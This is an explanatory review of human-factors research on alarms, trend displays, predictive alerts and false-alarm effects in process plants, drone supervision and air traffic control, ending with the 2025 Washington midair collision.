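The other experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), added an instant replay. Each of 35 members of the public used one of five versions of the display. The map showed about 50 aircraft, and each 15-minute session had five interruptions. People with the replay could watch what they had missed at 20 times normal speed.

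People with the live map alone took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching. With the basic replay they took 22 seconds and detected only about 60% of the changes, no more than with the live map. With the table they took one second and missed no changes. Yet people with the basic replay kept using it, more than 30 times a session, and showed no sign of losing trust in it.

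These large differences are good evidence that people should not rely on their eyes and memory to catch changes on a live display. They are much weaker evidence for trend displays, because neither experiment included a graph. The successful tool was a log of events that software had flagged as important, and in the second experiment a sound accompanied each new row, so it was closer to an alarm list than to a trend display. The replay did show history, but it failed. A graph shows the whole history at once, so nobody has to catch a change as it happens, but somebody still has to notice it on the graph.

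Smallman and St. John also set aside the question of how the software should decide which changes matter, so the table presumably contained few false alarms. Hodgetts (2015) warns that a tool of this kind that has been tested in one setting may harm a different part of the work.

Using naive realism to argue for trends raises a further difficulty, because if supervisors are poor judges of displays, experts' preference for trend displays also counts for little. Cook and Smallman partly avoided this problem by asking their experts what information they needed rather than which screens they liked. Smallman and St. John also acknowledge a more sensible reason for wanting realism, which is that users fear designers will remove something they need.

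### How experienced operators make their own trends

Control rooms once had trend displays everywhere, drawn by pens on moving paper. *Back to the Future*, a trade press article from Control Global, recalls that an experienced operator could stand in the middle of the room, turn in a circle and get a feel for the state of the plant. From the 1970s on, digital control systems replaced these paper recorders with screens that mostly showed numbers without their history. The article is a recollection and has no measurements, but it suggests that operators had skills for reading trends that the new screens made harder to use.

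Operators have since found ways to restore the history of a reading, as the nuclear operators did by writing later values on printed screens. Drone crews told Cook and Smallman that they write starting values on the screen with a dry-erase pen and circle the readings they want to monitor. One crew member said that developing and teaching such workarounds felt like 90% of their training.

Plant operators with more control over their screens build trend displays in two main ways, according to Smallman and Cook. Some place miniature graphs on the plant diagram, next to the equipment. Others make a separate screen of graphs of the values they care about. A graph beside the cooler shows which equipment it belongs to. On a separate screen, the operator can stack the graphs of temperature and valve position over the same hours. The operator can then see that the valve is opening while the temperature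 stays flat, which is the sign of a cooler in trouble.

The miniature graphs clutter a diagram that is usually crowded already, and the separate screen is one more thing to watch and relate mentally to the plant. When operators build their own versions, the next shift may also find them hard to use. Smallman and Cook conclude that designers should build support for monitoring trends into the system.

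### Designing the display

A designer has to choose how much time a graph covers. Nuclear Engineering International, an industry magazine, describes miniature graphs on large control room screens. Their designers found ten minutes a reasonable span, but no single span suited everything, because pressures can change within seconds, liquid levels within minutes, and temperatures more slowly still. For some key values they added graphs that cover hours. In the reactor example, the valve opens by less than one percentage point in ten minutes, so its line would look flat on a ten-minute graph.

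The vertical scale matters as much, because a rise from 40% to 50% looks like a gentle slope on a scale from 0 to 100 but fills the graph on a scale from 40 to 50. According to Control Global, operators never get used to a pattern if the software keeps changing the scale.

One remedy is to show the rate of change itself, so that the operator does not have to judge it from a slope. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, added it to a trend display as either a number or a line. This improved university students' performance in a simulated control task, particularly with the line. This may be because they could compare the line directly with the graph, whereas they had to interpret the number. It is less clear whether experienced operators would gain as much, since they have years of practice reading slopes.

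The software must also calculate the rate over some period. If a reading flickers by half a percentage point either way, two readings a minute apart can differ by a full point from flicker alone. That is an error of 60 points an hour, when the true rate is only five. Over an hour, the same flicker adds an error of at most one point an hour. But a rate averaged over an hour is slow to reflect a sudden change, so the designer has to balance a steady rate against a quick response.

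A projection extends the graph into the future. The simplest kind assumes that the present rate will continue, as the tank calculation did. For the valve at 50%, this gives (100 − 50) ÷ 5, or ten hours. If the deposits build up faster as the cooler gets dirtier, the real time will be shorter. More elaborate methods use a model of the process, but any projection can be wrong because of something it leaves out, as when the air traffic conflict alert doesn't account for a planned turn. A display that shows a range of possible paths is less likely to give the supervisor false confidence.

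Smallman and Cook's Trendicon replaces the graph with a small symbol. A black bar like the column of a thermometer shows how far the value is from normal, and a triangle shows which way it is moving. A bold outline means the value is getting worse. The symbol stays grey until the value reaches an alarm state, when it turns yellow or red. After two hours, the symbol for the reactor's valve would have a bar above normal, a triangle pointing up and a bold outline, but would still be grey. The supervisor can open the symbol to see the full graph.

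In principle, a supervisor could read the symbol faster than a graph and compare many symbols on one screen. But the designer has to set thresholds for "normal" and "getting worse", which means trading misses against false alarms, just as with an alarm. A symbol with the wrong outline doesn't interrupt the supervisor, though, as a false alarm would.

Smallman and Cook cite tests in which people identified aircraft faster and more accurately with a similar simplified symbol, but they give no such results for the Trendicon. They had applied for a patent on it, and Emerson, which makes control systems, was one of their work's sponsors.

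### One supervisor, several missions

The other sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, was interested in drones. In 2013, flying one drone on one mission took two or more people, and the military wanted one person to supervise several drones on several missions. Cook and Smallman feared that automatic anomaly detection would make this harder if designers were careless, because more vehicles mean more anomalies and possibly a flood of alerts.

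Smallman and Cook's answer was the Contextualized Trend Board, which gives each mission a row showing its schedule, importance and level of risk. Symbols like Trendicons summarise a few indicators of how the mission is going, and an extension on the side of each symbol shows the software's forecast. Other columns show context, such as the weather, and the courses of action available to the supervisor.

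In their example, a large red bar marks a communications mission as risky. Its resilience is falling, and the software projects that it will become critical. The context column shows that the weather is affecting the mission and that the indicators already account for it. The supervisor therefore has a likely cause before opening anything else, unlike the Reaper pilots with their altitude alert. The eight Air Force trainers whom Cook and Smallman interviewed similarly needed to see the type and severity of an anomaly immediately, but were willing to look up its exact duration.

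The software has to combine readings from vehicles and sensors to fit a mission into one row, and this can hide a fault. If a score is the average of ten readings and one falls from 100 to 40, the score falls by only six points. The designers could use the worst reading as the score, but then one faulty sensor could make a healthy mission look critical.

The board was an early prototype that Smallman and Cook were still revising with military experts. They published no data on whether it helped supervisors detect problems sooner or manage more missions. It shows what a trend display for this job might look like, but the argument that it would work is based on the experiments with other displays.

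### The wrong values, and failures without drift

Smallman and Cook concede only one disadvantage of proactive monitoring, that a supervisor may choose the wrong values to follow. That mistake could be serious in the reactor. A supervisor who had chosen to follow the temperature would have seen a flat line for 12 hours, because the controller masked the problem. That supervisor might well be worse off than one with no trend display, since the flat line would seem to confirm that the process was stable.

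Following more values would not help much. Smallman and Cook themselves blame cluttered screens on users who add too many readings and overestimate how well they can search the resulting screens. Burns suggests ecological interface design, in which the display shows the physical relationships that govern the process. For the reactor, it might compare the heat that the reaction produces with the cooling needed to remove it. This makes more kinds of fault visible in one picture, but the designer still has to know which relationships matter. Alarms also depend on the designer's foresight, but a control system can check thousands of limits without using any of the supervisor's attention.

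Even with the right indicator, a trend display can't give advance warning of a sudden failure. A pipe can burst or a compressor can stop when every graph has been level until then. A pressure collapse that lasts six seconds takes up one hundredth of the width of a ten-minute graph, and a supervisor who is looking elsewhere won't see it until the next glance. A projection based on the preceding minutes would have shown the pressure staying steady. The graphs may still help the supervisor work out what failed first, but the supervisor needs an alarm to know that something has failed.

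## The case for combining alarms with trends and evidence

Many designers favor combining alarms with graphs, because an alarm gets the attention of a supervisor who is looking elsewhere and a graph shows what has been happening. They think an alarm should come with some of the evidence behind it, so the supervisor can judge how likely the problem is, how long there is to act or where in the plant to look without first searching other screens. NOVA Chemicals, for example, designed operator screens that show alarms and trends together.

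In the reactor with the fouled cooler, the designer could set an alarm to sound when the valve is 70% open and display a graph of its position over the last 12 hours. The alarm would sound after six hours, leaving six more before cooling runs short. Nobody would have to watch the graph until then. The supervisor could then see that the valve had been opening steadily, which suggests a problem with the cooler rather than a sudden valve fault. The designer would still have to think in advance to monitor the valve.

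David Woods, who studies how people deal with faults in complex systems, set out conditions for a good interruption in 1995. As Sarter summarises them, people should be able to notice the signal while doing other work, tell from it what the interruption is about, and assess it without giving it their full attention. A plain alarm horn meets only the first condition.

### Alerts that come in steps

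A graded alert has more than two states. These states can show how urgent a problem is, as the priorities on a plant's alarm list do, or how likely it is to be real. To show likelihood, the designer adds a second threshold.

Suppose the vibration monitor on the pumps shows red above the high threshold from the earlier table and amber between the middle and high thresholds. In 1,000 checks, it will give 29 red alerts, 17 of them true, and 39 amber alerts, two of them true. A red alert is true 59% of the time and an amber one 5%. With the middle threshold alone, the supervisor would get the same 68 alerts, but they would all look alike, and each would have a 28% chance of being true.

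Grading the alerts helps only if the supervisor treats the two colours differently, for instance by going straight to the pump on red but looking at the vibration graph first on amber. Grading doesn't improve the sensor, so a supervisor who responds to every alert gets the same result as with the middle threshold, and one who ignores amber gets the same result as with the high threshold.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts in 1988. Participants mainly did a tracking task, but they also had to decide whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor alerted them to how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. However, only four people took part, and the benefit was narrower than that conclusion suggests.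 Graded alerts did not affect tracking, and they improved decisions about the numbers only when the tracking was difficult.

That account of the 1988 results comes from *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, a 2007 paper in which Wickens and Colcombe also reported a less favourable test. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying. Meanwhile, a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds on a small traffic display, and the pilots had to pick out any that would pass within three miles. The two-state alarm turned the border of the display red or announced a conflict by voice. The three-state alarm added an amber border, or the spoken word "traffic", for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles and were hard to judge.

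On average, the extra alert level did not make the pilots faster or more accurate at finding conflicts. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. They responded faster to graded alerts when the tracking was easy but slower when it was hard, the reverse of the 1988 pattern. In the second experiment, which had more false alarms, graded alerts made the pilots less accurate when the tracking was hard.

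The alert levels in this test carried little information, however. In the first experiment, 57% of the aircraft were real conflicts. By the paper's counts, the top-level alert was right 81% of the time, hardly better than the 78% of the two-state alert it replaced. The middle level was right 48% of the time, so it left the pilot about as unsure as before. Pilots gained almost nothing from having one more signal to interpret. The two colours on the pump monitor differ far more.

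Colcombe's dissertation covers four experiments with the same kind of traffic display, perhaps including these two, and also found that graded alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold. In some other laboratory work, graded alerts have done better than two-state alarms with a low threshold, but a two-state alarm with a higher threshold can do better still. This makes sense if people mostly ignore the lower alert level, because they are then in effect using a high-threshold alarm with an extra signal.

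Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, had 92 volunteers handle three events in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Some volunteers saw alarms coloured yellow, orange or red by priority, while others saw every alarm in white. The four groups also differed in whether their instructions were on paper, on a screen or from an AI system. The group with coloured alarms and paper instructions rated its instructions slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs. These ratings are opinions about the instructions more than the alarms, and Amazu and colleagues left the analysis of actual performance for later.

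### A countdown to the limit

A predictive alert counts down the time until a value is projected to reach its limit. A supervisor with several problems at once can compare them by the time remaining, without having to know how much a degree matters for one machine or a bar of pressure for another.

Trujillo (1997), in *Pilot performance with predictive system status information*, noted that pilots strongly preferred predictions about aircraft systems but that nobody had measured a benefit. Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, noted a similar gap for workload.

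*Predictive Information* (Trujillo, Bruneau and Press, 2008) describes a later NASA experiment that did measure a benefit. Six private pilots and six non-pilots used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched for a fault in one of three simulated systems. When they noticed a fault, they identified the affected system and worked through a checklist. In some runs they had no prediction. In others, a predicted time such as 1:20 appeared either at the end of an alert message or on the gauge at the start of the alert range.

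With a countdown, people noticed failures after an average of 33 seconds instead of 64, and started the checklist about 30 seconds sooner. The failures took 39 to 199 seconds to trigger an alert, so in the quickest cases 30 seconds was most of the time available.

The countdown did not consistently help people identify the right fault. Accuracy depended on the design of the gauges and on whether the person was a pilot. Pilots did best at finding the failed system with either no countdown or one on the gauge, while non-pilots did better with one in the alert message. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that pilots were scanning the gauges anyway, whereas people without that habit found a message easier to spot.

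In a questionnaire, participants also said that the countdown reduced the work of finding the failed component by about 53%, and they rated it well above having no prediction. These results are opinions, whereas the researchers timed the 31 seconds.

Even the timed result comes from ideal conditions. Every countdown in the experiment was accurate, so a time appeared only when there was a fault. In effect, Trujillo and colleagues compared a set of gauges with the same gauges plus an early alarm that was never wrong, so it is unsurprising that people noticed faults sooner with the countdown. The experiment shows roughly how much time a perfect prediction saves, and a real one would save less.

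### Early warning of plant alarms

The same idea can work for a whole set of alarms. The software lists the alarms it predicts are about to sound, so the operator sees the next stage of a fault before it happens.

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 61 chemical engineering students, most in their third or fourth year. The students monitored a simulated column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. It had 23 measurements, eight with alarms. When a fault developed, students had to choose its cause from a list and could answer at any point. Clicking on a measurement opened a graph of its last 20 seconds.

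Each student made two diagnoses with early warning and two without, not counting practice runs. The warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms, and every alarm that the software predicted did sound.

With early warnings, the students took an average of 124 seconds to diagnose a fault, compared with 144 seconds without them, a statistically significant difference. Their diagnoses were no more accurate. They averaged 0.65 with the warnings and 0.70 without, on a scale where 1 is the right cause and 0.5 is a wrong cause in the right part of the column, a difference that could be due to chance.

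Adhitya and colleagues explain that early warning gives people the same information sooner, so they reach the same conclusion sooner. The times for one fault, a failing pump, fit this explanation. Students with early warning answered after 153 seconds on average, when the software had listed six alarms. Students without it answered after 174 seconds, when five alarms had sounded. Both groups were working from about the same list, but the students with early warning had seen 21 seconds less of the readings, and a predicted alarm adds only what the software has already worked out from those readings.

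The average also obscures a difference between students. The third with the highest scores averaged 0.94 in both conditions but were faster with early warning. The third with the lowest scores fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with early warning. They opened fewer graphs, and more of those they opened showed measurements in alarm, so they may have followed the warnings instead of looking for the cause. Adhitya and colleagues give no significance test for this fall, which is based on 40 diagnoses in each condition, so it justifies little more than another study. It is still a worrying hint, because such an aid should help people who find diagnosis hard.

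Even so, 77% of the students rated the predictions as helpful, choosing one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. The predictions did help them work faster, but their scores give no evidence that the predictions helped them find the right cause.

The students could not act on the plant, so the experiment does not show whether diagnosing faults twenty seconds faster would have prevented anything. Adhitya and colleagues propose a version in which participants correct the fault and researchers measure how long the plant stays in an abnormal state, which would capture both speed and accuracy. They also acknowledge that real operators have far more experience and watch far larger plants.

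### Alarm histories laid out by time and equipment

During an alarm flood, the most useful evidence may be the pattern of the alarms, but an ordinary alarm list hides it. New alarms go to the top and push older ones down. If an alarm arrives every five or six seconds and the screen has room for 30, each one drops off the first page within three minutes. The operator may be on another screen during that time, dealing with the problem that caused the alarm.

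The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, concluded in 2006 that engineers could not cut alarm floods to a manageable size just by reducing the number of alarms. In 2007 and 2008 it tested other ways to lay out alarms with operators from Sasol's synthetic fuel plants at Secunda in South Africa. The researchers describe the trial in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*.

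They compared three displays. The first was the usual list of alarms in order of arrival. The second added a panel above the list for each area of equipment, with an icon for every alarm and the newest at the top. The third gave each area a row of alarms with the newest at the right, as on a trend display. The rows show past alarms rather than readings, but an operator can use them to see where trouble began and spread. On all three displays, the operator could select one area to see only its alarms in the list.

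The 45 participants were working console operators from four plants. Each had two hours of training, which included a strategy for alarm floods. They were to find the area that needed attention, show only its alarms, look for a pattern, record what was wrong, and then acknowledge all of the area's alarms together.

Each operator then faced six simulated floods of eight to ten minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, 11 times the usual threshold for a flood. The smallest had 32 alarms and the largest 316. The refinery and pipeline professionals in the earlier alarm-rate experiment needed about 26 seconds per alarm when busy, so they would have handled about 23 of the 110. But an average flood had only about 30 distinct alarms, and the rest were repeats. The alarms in each flood came from six to 11 areas. With eight areas, an operator who selected one would see about 14 entries,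 from about four distinct alarms.

The operators had to identify the equipment in trouble, the alarms that mattered and the underlying fault, but they did not have to fix anything. Those who followed the strategy more closely scored better, and the strategy helped more with the time-based display than with the plain list. Operators were most aware of the alarms when they used the time-based display and the strategy together.

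So a new display was not enough, and operators could do well with the old list if they used a good strategy. But the article does not give the size of any of these effects, and the evidence on strategy is a correlation. Operators chose whether to follow the training, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to adopt the strategy and might have scored well without it.

Many operators did not adopt the strategy. They went back to using the alarm list as they did at work and ignored the overview, which reduced all three displays to a single list. The training had not included feedback on their performance. Some thought they performed better without the strategy because they were aware of fewer alarms, but they were missing alarms. Operators feel in control when they see few alarms, and they have no way of noticing the ones they miss. Training for such a display should therefore score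 operators and show them what they missed.

After the simulations, the researchers installed the time-based display in a control room for three months. Half the operators at one console and all of them at the other chose it over the old list. They said it helped them connect alarms with equipment and separate new problems from old ones, and they asked to keep it. This is good evidence that people will use the display in real work, which matters because so many had reverted to old habits. But their preference doesn't show that they performed better with it. The same group of operators had misjudged their own performance in the simulator, and the article reports no measure of how they handled real alarm floods.

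Two of the article's four authors were at Sasol and Honeywell during the trial. Sasol later adopted the display, and Honeywell developed it as a product called Alarm Tracker.

Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) report a firmer result from the same research programme in the journal paper *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*. They compared the list with the new display in a simulator, using 24 certified operators. When operators used the new display with the strategy, they responded to more process events and made fewer false responses than with the list. The researchers credit this improvement to the display and the training together.

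### More to read, and new ways to be wrong

Combined designs also give the supervisor more to take in. Nearly half of the students in the early-warning experiment rated the amount of information on their screens towards the "overwhelming" end of the scale, even though they were watching only a single column with eight alarms. In the traffic experiments, pilots did worse at tracking when they had a third alert level. Supervisors may welcome the extra evidence when they have spare time, but they have the least time to read it during a fault.

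Each addition can also fail in a way that a plain alarm can't. A graded alert can show a real fault at the wrong level. Two of the 19 faults the pump monitor catches appear as amber alerts. The other 37 amber alerts are false, so a supervisor who has learned to ignore amber will miss both faults. When an operator filters the alarm list by equipment, a new problem in another area appears only in the overview, which many of the Sasol operators had stopped using.

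A small error in the rate can make a countdown badly wrong. A reactor that is eight degrees below its alarm and warming by half a degree a minute will reach the alarm in 16 minutes. If the software overestimates the rate by a quarter of a degree a minute, it shows about 11 minutes. If it underestimates the rate by the same amount, it shows 32 minutes, and this larger error encourages the supervisor to wait.

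Predictions also make it harder for a supervisor to learn how far to trust the system. The supervisor can usually check whether the condition reported by an ordinary alarm was present. But if the system predicts an alarm, the supervisor opens the spare cooler, and no alarm sounds, the supervisor can't easily tell whether opening the cooler prevented the alarm or the prediction was wrong.

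## Do false alarms make supervisors stop responding?

In many laboratory experiments, people have answered alarms late or not at all once most of them proved false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Researchers who looked for this effect in air traffic control, where false alerts are common, mostly did not find it.

### Answering all, some or none of the alarms

Suppose that three alarms in ten are true, that the supervisor cannot tell which, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. A supervisor who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time. A supervisor who picks three alarms in ten at random and answers only those does worse:

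(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.58, or 58%

Psychologists call this second strategy probability matching, because the person's response rate roughly matches the share of alarms that are true. All-or-nothing responding means answering every alarm or none. If the alarms look alike, matching never outperforms the better of these two options. Which option is better depends on how much more harm a missed fault does than a needless response.

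Many people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, responding about as often as the alarm is true. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants matched, and about one in ten treated all the alarms alike. In the same year Getty and colleagues found that participants responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slowly when only 25% were.

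Manzey and colleagues, who describe both studies, covered a wider range in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system checked the quality of each container of product. A red light came on when the system classified a container as bad, and the student then sent it for rework or let it through. Between alarms, the students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They earned money for correct orders and for correct decisions about containers, and the two kinds of wrong decision cost them the same amount.

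Each experiment had five groups, all with the same alarm system. It caught 80% of bad containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of good ones. Only the share of bad containers differed between groups, from 5% to 81%, which raised the positive predictive value from 10% to 90%. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the system's true figures, so they didn't have to guess how reliable the alarms were.

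In the first experiment, 56 people had no information except the alarm. By the second half, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of theirs. These averages combine people who behaved very differently, although at the low end they look like probability matching. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of the 35 people ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost every alarm.

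The people who answered only some alarms usually answered a larger share of them than matching would predict. On average, they answered 20% of alarms when 10% were true and 66% when 50% were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these people disliked ignoring an alarm outright and settled on a compromise.

When most of the alarms were false, ignoring them was sensible under the rules of this experiment. It gave the most correct decisions and left more time for ordering chemicals, which the groups with less reliable alarms did better. In a real plant, where a miss usually does more harm, answering every alarm would often be the better choice. Manzey and colleagues accept that the equal penalties may have led people to ignore more alarms than operators would. They also note that responding took only a mouse click, which may have made people more willing to answer when most alarms were true.

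They draw two practical conclusions for alarms that nobody can check. If most of the alarms are true, people will answer all of them anyway, so designers might as well automate the response. If most are false but a miss would be dangerous, the organisation should order people to answer every alarm instead of letting them decide. Airline pilots already have such a rule for cockpit warnings of an imminent collision.

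### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could look at the raw data before deciding. To do so, they opened a menu, chose the container and waited two seconds for an image of the heat inside it. The image was always accurate. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

Almost nobody ignored the alarms any more. Checking was the most common response in every group where 70% or fewer of the alarms were true, including the group where only 10% were true. People mostly responded without checking only when 90% of the alarms were true.

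As a result, people with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions, handling 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true. This was because checking an alarm always led to the right decision, and people sometimes made mistakes when they trusted a fairly reliable alarm instead.

Checking alarms took time from other work. With a predictive value of 10%, 100 containers produce about 42 alarms, four of them true. Checking all 42 takes more than five and a half minutes. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, people completed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 for the same groups in the first experiment.

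People checked alarms that were false nine times in ten far more often than alarms that were true nine times in ten. Uncertainty alone does not explain this, because both kinds of alarm are equally predictable, and the penalties were equal. Manzey and colleagues think the chemical plant story may have made a miss seem worse than a false alarm. People may also find it easier to accept a mistake made by following a warning than one made by ignoring it.

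The third experiment, with 60 people, made checking harder by requiring participants to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern across the groups stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

The fourth experiment used the eight-second check again and gave another 60 people a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. This had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were true, people now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, most people responded without checking.

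The table shows the most common response in each group.

| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | None dominant | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | None dominant | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Answer | Check | Check | Answer |
| 90% | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

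The last two columns are the most useful comparison for a designer. Nearly doubling the length of the check had little effect, but giving people more to do brought back the cry-wolf effect for the least reliable alarms. The busy group with 10% true alarms still made the highest share of correct decisions in that experiment. That share is a poor measure of safety, because someone in that group who ignored every alarm would be right 90% of the time and miss every real fault the system detected.

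A few misses were enough to make people distrust the system when it was silent, but false alarms did not seem to have that effect. In the second experiment, people whose system was correct in 98% of its silences checked almost none of them, while people whose system was correct in 93% checked about 40%. With the extra task, the 93% group checked only about 9%. Raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore lead people to spend the time checking silences instead, at least when they aren't busy.

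### Pilots with a lower alert threshold

Wickens and Colcombe's traffic-display experiments give some evidence on whether lowering an alert's threshold, which causes more false alarms, harms the person receiving the alerts. In their first experiment, the two-state alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in every 80 aircraft. In the second, they lowered the threshold, and the alert made 16 false alarms and four misses. The share of alerts that were true fell from 78% to about 70%.

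The student pilots did better with the lower threshold, which was used in the second experiment. Their sensitivity (d′) was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, although the alert was about equally sensitive in both. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, presumably because an alert that rarely misses a conflict lets a pilot spend less time watching the traffic. Overall they were no slower to respond, though they took about a second longer when the tracking was easy and when the alert was graded.

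Wickens and Colcombe call this delay a cry-wolf effect, but their evidence for it is mixed. Pilots with the ordinary two-state alert complied more readily with true alerts in the second experiment than in the first. The researchers also could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. Part of it may come from the delay, since a pilot who responds later has seen more of the other aircraft's path.

The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different pilots and because misses fell as false alarms rose. It supports a low threshold when about 70% of alerts are still true, but Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same for systems in which fewer than half of alerts are true.

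### False alerts in air traffic control

The best-known field study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), examined aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts at US centres that control traffic between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them later, as they would if false alerts caused a cry-wolf effect. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but apparently because more of their alerts were false and needed no response. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference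 paper on a nearly identical set of 497 alerts, also reports that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where more alerts were false.

This is good evidence about ordinary work at those centres, and it conflicts with the laboratory results less than it seems to. Between 42% and 72% of the alerts at each centre were true, and Getty's participants also responded quickly in that range. They slowed down only when a smaller share of the alerts was true.

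The study also contains few alerts that could have revealed a cry-wolf effect. About 270 of the 495 were true. In the FAA's recordings, when controllers responded at all, they had already acted before the alert in two-thirds of cases. If the same was true here, controllers might have needed only about 90 of the true alerts. A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in 90 cases from several centres.

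In a larger study by the FAA itself, Allendoerfer and colleagues matched radio recordings to 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at 22 facilities. They estimate that 81–87% of the conflict alerts and 87–97% of the low-altitude warnings were nuisances or unnecessary. These figures are far above the 45% that Wickens and colleagues found, mainly because they include alerts about real conflicts that the controller had already acted on.

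For traffic between airports, controllers made no response to 62% of conflict alerts, and 67% of the responses they did make came before the alert. The estimate follows from these two figures:

62% + (38% × 67%) = 87%

The same calculation gives the 81% for traffic near airports. It counts every unanswered alert as a nuisance unless an official error followed. That is usually fair, since about half of the aircraft in the conflict alerts between airports were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements, and 31% of those alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. But if a controller overlooked a real warning and luckily no error followed, that alert would also count as a nuisance. The estimate therefore can't show whether nuisance alerts make controllers overlook real ones.

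Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that so many nuisance alerts desensitise controllers, but they base this on research in other fields, such as hospitals. In their own data, when a controller's first instruction came after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds for conflict alerts and 38 seconds for low-altitude warnings, even though a larger share of the low-altitude warnings were nuisances. This suggests that the share of nuisance alerts alone doesn't determine how fast controllers respond, but the comparison is rough because it includes only 23 conflict alerts and nine low-altitude warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers often wait on purpose to see how a conflict develops.

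They also cite a rule of thumb that people do better without an automated aid if its reliability is below 70%, and they compare this with the share of nuisance alerts, which is a different measure. In the research behind the rule, reliability is the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to sound an alarm. The pump monitor with the middle threshold gets 950 of 1,000 checks right, so its reliability is 95%, although only 28% of its alarms are true.

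Even for reliability, the cutoff is uncertain. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies and estimated the cutoff at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no statistically significant link between an aid's predictive value and how much it helps people. When they applied the cutoff to an FAA tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, the tool met it if they counted a large set of cases where the tool was correctly silent, but not if they counted none.

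In other places, far more of the alerts are false. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic control system over 11 months, a little under one a day. Experts judged 313 of them (99%) false. They also surveyed 26 controllers, and 73% said false alerts increased their workload, while 38% said false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

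These are the controllers' own impressions, which may differ from how they respond. Two true alerts in 11 months are too few to show whether controllers have become slower to answer them. Field studies generally have this problem, because the systems most likely to cause a cry-wolf effect give so few true alarms that researchers can hardly measure the effect.

Accident reports give some reason to worry. In 2006 the NTSB wrote to the FAA about ten accidents in which aircraft flew into the ground and one midair collision. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, the board had concluded that in each case controllers either missed the alert or did not act on it properly. An earlier investigation found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

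Investigators studied the 11 accidents because something went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often controllers miss true alerts. The field studies, by contrast, can miss rare failures. In the FAA's wider sample, none of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings led to an official error, but a failure too rare to appear in a sample of that size could still cause accidents across a whole country.

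### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. A conflict alert had gone off in the control tower. The NTSB's chairwoman presented the board's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

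About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for keeping clear of an aircraft they can see. The controller agreed. Because of radio interference, the crew had not heard the word "circling", which meant that the jet was going to turn towards a different runway.

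According to Soper (2026), in a presentation to the board titled *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. The controller then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter had briefly pressed a microphone key, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew again said they had the aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved. The controller was talking to another airplane's crew when the two aircraft collided.

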